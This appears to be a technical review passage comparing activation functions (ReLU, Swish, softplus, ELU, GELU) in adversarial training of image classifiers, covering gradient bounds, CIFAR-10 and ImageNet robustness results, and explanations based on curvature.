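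The gradient of the worst-case loss can jump as a weight changes, even in a model with no activation function. Take a model with one weight θ, the input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)), and let the adversary change x by up to 0.6. The worst input is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when θ is negative. Near θ = 0 the gradient with respect to θ is about half the input, so it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ passes zero. If the adversary can change x by up to 1.2, the gradient jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input.

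For a general smooth network, suppose the weight gradient changes by at most A per unit change in the weights and by at most B per unit change in the input. Write F_ε for the worst-case loss with perturbations of size at most ε. Then

$$\|\nabla F_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla F_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon B .$$

The term 2εB does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so it allows for a jump. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add two constants to the bound for the jumps at kinks. A smooth activation removes those two constants but leaves 2εB. (A penalty γ above L would prevent the jumps altogether.)

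Liu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, shifted its weights slightly in opposite directions, and compared the perturbations PGD found. The perturbations stayed similar when the direction was random, but differed much more when the weights moved along the direction in which the loss curved most. They did not compare activation functions, so the experiment does not show how much of these differences comes from ReLU.

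ReLU also has a weakness unrelated to its kink. If a unit outputs zero for every training example, small perturbations usually don't change its output, so adversarial training favours these dead units. If a whole layer dies, the network gives the same output for every input and the layers before it stop learning. This happens mostly in narrow networks with a large ε. It probably does not explain the ImageNet gains, since a smooth activation that is also zero for all negative inputs gained 7.3 points over ReLU.

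### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues got a less consistent result when they repeated their comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but ELU and Swish, the best activation on ImageNet, both did significantly worse than ReLU. Their training error was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 points for Swish and 10.6 points for ELU.

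Other groups found different rankings. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared six activations in WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer network. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same architecture with a different set. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, with perturbations limited to about 8/255. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 photographs to the training data, and Dai and colleagues added six million synthetic images. Yu and colleagues used ResNet-18 without extra images, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

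| Activation | Largest second derivative | Gowal and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | unbounded | 58.41% | 59.27% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 59.37% | not tested | 51.69% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 59.54% | 55.10% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1 | 56.48% | 50.79% | 43.11% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.25 | 57.83% | 49.14% | not tested |

ELU did worse than ReLU in all three studies, although Sinha and colleagues recommend it as one of two activations for their guarantee. GELU did slightly better than ReLU in both studies that included it. Swish did better in one study and clearly worse in the other two. Gowal and colleagues concluded that "ReLU remains a good choice."

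Some of the disagreement may come from training settings. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared ReLU with Swish, softplus and GELU after choosing a suitable weight decay for each. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. ReLU did best in most combinations of data set and network size with a basic form of adversarial training, but smooth activations, particularly Swish, beat it with a more advanced recipe.

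It makes sense that weight decay matters more for smooth activations. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so the function has the same shape at every scale. Softplus and Swish are nearly linear across a small range of inputs around zero but bend noticeably across a larger range, so if weight decay shrinks the inputs, it makes the network more linear. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* also found that smooth activations need the scale factors in batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's inputs and then rescales them, to be exempt from weight decay. This fits the explanation, because those factors directly set how large the inputs are.

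### How sharp the bend should be

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, looked at the sharpness of the bend instead of at smoothness as such. They used the adjustable form of Swish, t/(1 + e^(−βt)), whose largest second derivative is β/2. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD, then measured accuracy under a stronger PGD attack:

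| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% |
| Swish, β = 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% |
| Swish, β = 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% |
| Swish, β = 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% |
| Swish, β = 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 82.46% | 49.25% |

A gentler bend greatly reduces overfitting, the gap in performance between training and test images, even when the activation function still has a kink. Singla and colleagues also tested leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope k for negative ones. With k = 0.5, the slope jumps by only ½, and the gap was 4 points, compared with 33 for ordinary ReLU.

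However, a smaller gap did not mean better accuracy on new images, since test accuracy rose with β all the way to 10. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, fully trained networks were 24.29% accurate under attack with ordinary Swish and 18.81% with ReLU. But when Singla and colleagues stopped training at the point that did best on a separate validation set, ReLU reached 25.91% and Swish 25.82%. Most of Swish's advantage in the fully trained networks therefore came from avoiding a decline in accuracy late in training, which early stopping also avoids.

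Singla and colleagues also give a geometric argument for low-curvature activations. If the gradient and the margin stay the same, less upward curvature means that the nearest adversarial example is further away. They confirmed that sharper activations produce more curvature with respect to the input. But training also changes the gradient and the margin, so we can't use the argument to predict which network will end up more robust, and the test results for Swish are the opposite of what it would suggest.

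Dai and colleagues made the sharpness, β, a trainable parameter shared by all units. With the six million synthetic images, learning β raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 60.94% for softplus and from 55.10% to 60.37% for Swish. Both results exceeded ReLU's 59.27%, and training moved both activations towards the shape of ReLU. Without the synthetic images, Swish with a trainable β did slightly worse than ordinary Swish, at 47.03% against 47.51%.

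The best result, 61.96%, came from a version of Swish with a second trainable parameter that changes its response to negative inputs. Training drove this parameter to zero, which left one-parameter Swish, yet the network scored 1.59 points higher than one trained with one-parameter Swish from the start. On ResNet-18, the difference was 3.01 points. Differences this large can therefore come from how training proceeds, even when the activations end up in the same family.

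Robust networks have used both smooth activations and ReLU. Gowal and colleagues used Swish in their strongest CIFAR-10 network, which reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack with extra training data. In 2021, Dai and colleagues used the version of Swish with two adjustable numbers to reach first place in their category on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* kept ReLU in its recommended design.

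### A peak between 4 and 10

The most systematic test is the one by Yu and colleagues in March 2026. They used a family of activations that starts with softplus and produces each further member by multiplying the derivative of the previous one by the input:

$$f_0(t)=\frac1\beta\ln\left(1+e^{\beta t}\right),\qquad f_1(t)=t\,f_0'(t),\qquad f_2(t)=t\,f_1'(t).$$

The function f₁ is the adjustable Swish. The largest second derivatives are β/4 for f₀, β/2 for f₁ and β for f₂, so different forms can have the same maximum curvature.

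Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three forms, for every whole number β from 1 to 50. They used DAJAT, which combines adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The three accuracy curves differ clearly when plotted against β, but they nearly coincide when plotted against the largest second derivative, for values up to about 15. Accuracy rises until the largest second derivative is about 4, peaks between 4 and 10, and falls beyond 10, most steeply for f₂.

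They found the same pattern with Swish in several other settings. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 with TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, and separately with DKL, which uses a modified measure of how far two predictions differ. They also trained WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

When their largest second derivative was 7, the three forms reached 54.57%, 54.79% and 54.49% accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, about three points higher than ReLU or GELU. They also classified more unperturbed images correctly than ReLU did.

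Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once. Gowal and colleagues report a spread of about 0.2 points between repeated runs of their ReLU baseline, so a gain of three points is unlikely to be pure chance, but single runs cannot locate the ends of the preferred range precisely. Yu and colleagues also tuned the curvature of their own family of activations but left the others in their usual forms, which favours their family. The preferred range should depend on weight decay and normalisation, since these affect the size of each unit's inputs.

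Two results do not fit the pattern. ELU has a larger maximum second derivative than GELU, 1 against 0.8, but scored more than eight points lower in the same comparison. On ImageNet, Swish, with a maximum of 0.5, beat softplus at β = 10, with a maximum of 2.5, by 3.6 points. The ImageNet networks were trained against a one-step attack, which may explain the difference, but the range from 4 to 10 has so far been found only on small images.

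Yu and colleagues took the family from an earlier paper, *RCR-AF* (2025), which presents smoothness as an advantage of GELU and Swish over ReLU. It mistakenly describes ReLU as creating discontinuous decision boundaries that attacks exploit. A ReLU network's output is continuous, and only its slope jumps. The newer results suggest that smoothness alone is not enough, since Swish and ELU in their usual forms did worse than ReLU.

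### Why the best activation is so sharp

The preferred range conflicts with the guarantee, which works best with as little curvature as possible. A largest second derivative of 7 is seven times that of ELU and about 73 times that of the sigmoid. Softplus has this value at β = 28, where it differs from ReLU by at most 0.025. In the earlier example with one hidden layer, raising β from 1 to 28 would reduce the reach of the guarantee for the wrong label's lead from 2.4 to about 0.09.

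Robust accuracy rises as the curvature increases to 4, then falls. If smooth activations helped mainly by making the inner maximisation easier, accuracy should be highest at low curvature. Yu and colleagues explain the rise and the fall differently, and neither explanation involves the search for perturbations.

They argue that when the activation has low curvature, the network is too close to linear to represent what it needs to. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, softplus stays within about 0.03 of its tangent at zero when β = 1, but departs from it by up to 0.23 when β = 28. As evidence, they found that networks trained without any attack also lose accuracy when the activation's largest second derivative is below 4.

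At high curvature, they blame the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Many researchers associate sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply when the weights change, with poor performance on new data. For a network with one hidden layer and the squared loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative with respect to the weight from input j to unit k is

$$\big(a_k\,\sigma'(z_k)\,x_j\big)^2+(f-y)\,a_k\,\sigma''(z_k)\,x_j^2,$$

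where z_k is the unit's input and a_k its output weight. While the network still makes errors, a large σ″ can make the second term large. Yu and colleagues measured the typical size of these second derivatives in ResNet-18 and found it smallest when the largest σ″ was between 4 and 10.

The match is suggestive, but the formula does not explain why the measured values also rise below 4, where the σ″ term should shrink, all else being equal. A more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues measured networks trained without attacks and used the results to explain the robustness of adversarially trained ones.

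Standard and adversarial training can produce very different curvature in the loss. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights during gradient descent. In standard training it rises and then hovers around 2/η, where η is the step size. In adversarial training it rises, then oscillates downwards to a much lower level. Feng and Paudice did not vary the activation, so their results do not contradict the explanation. Testing it would require measuring the curvature of adversarially trained networks across the same range of β.
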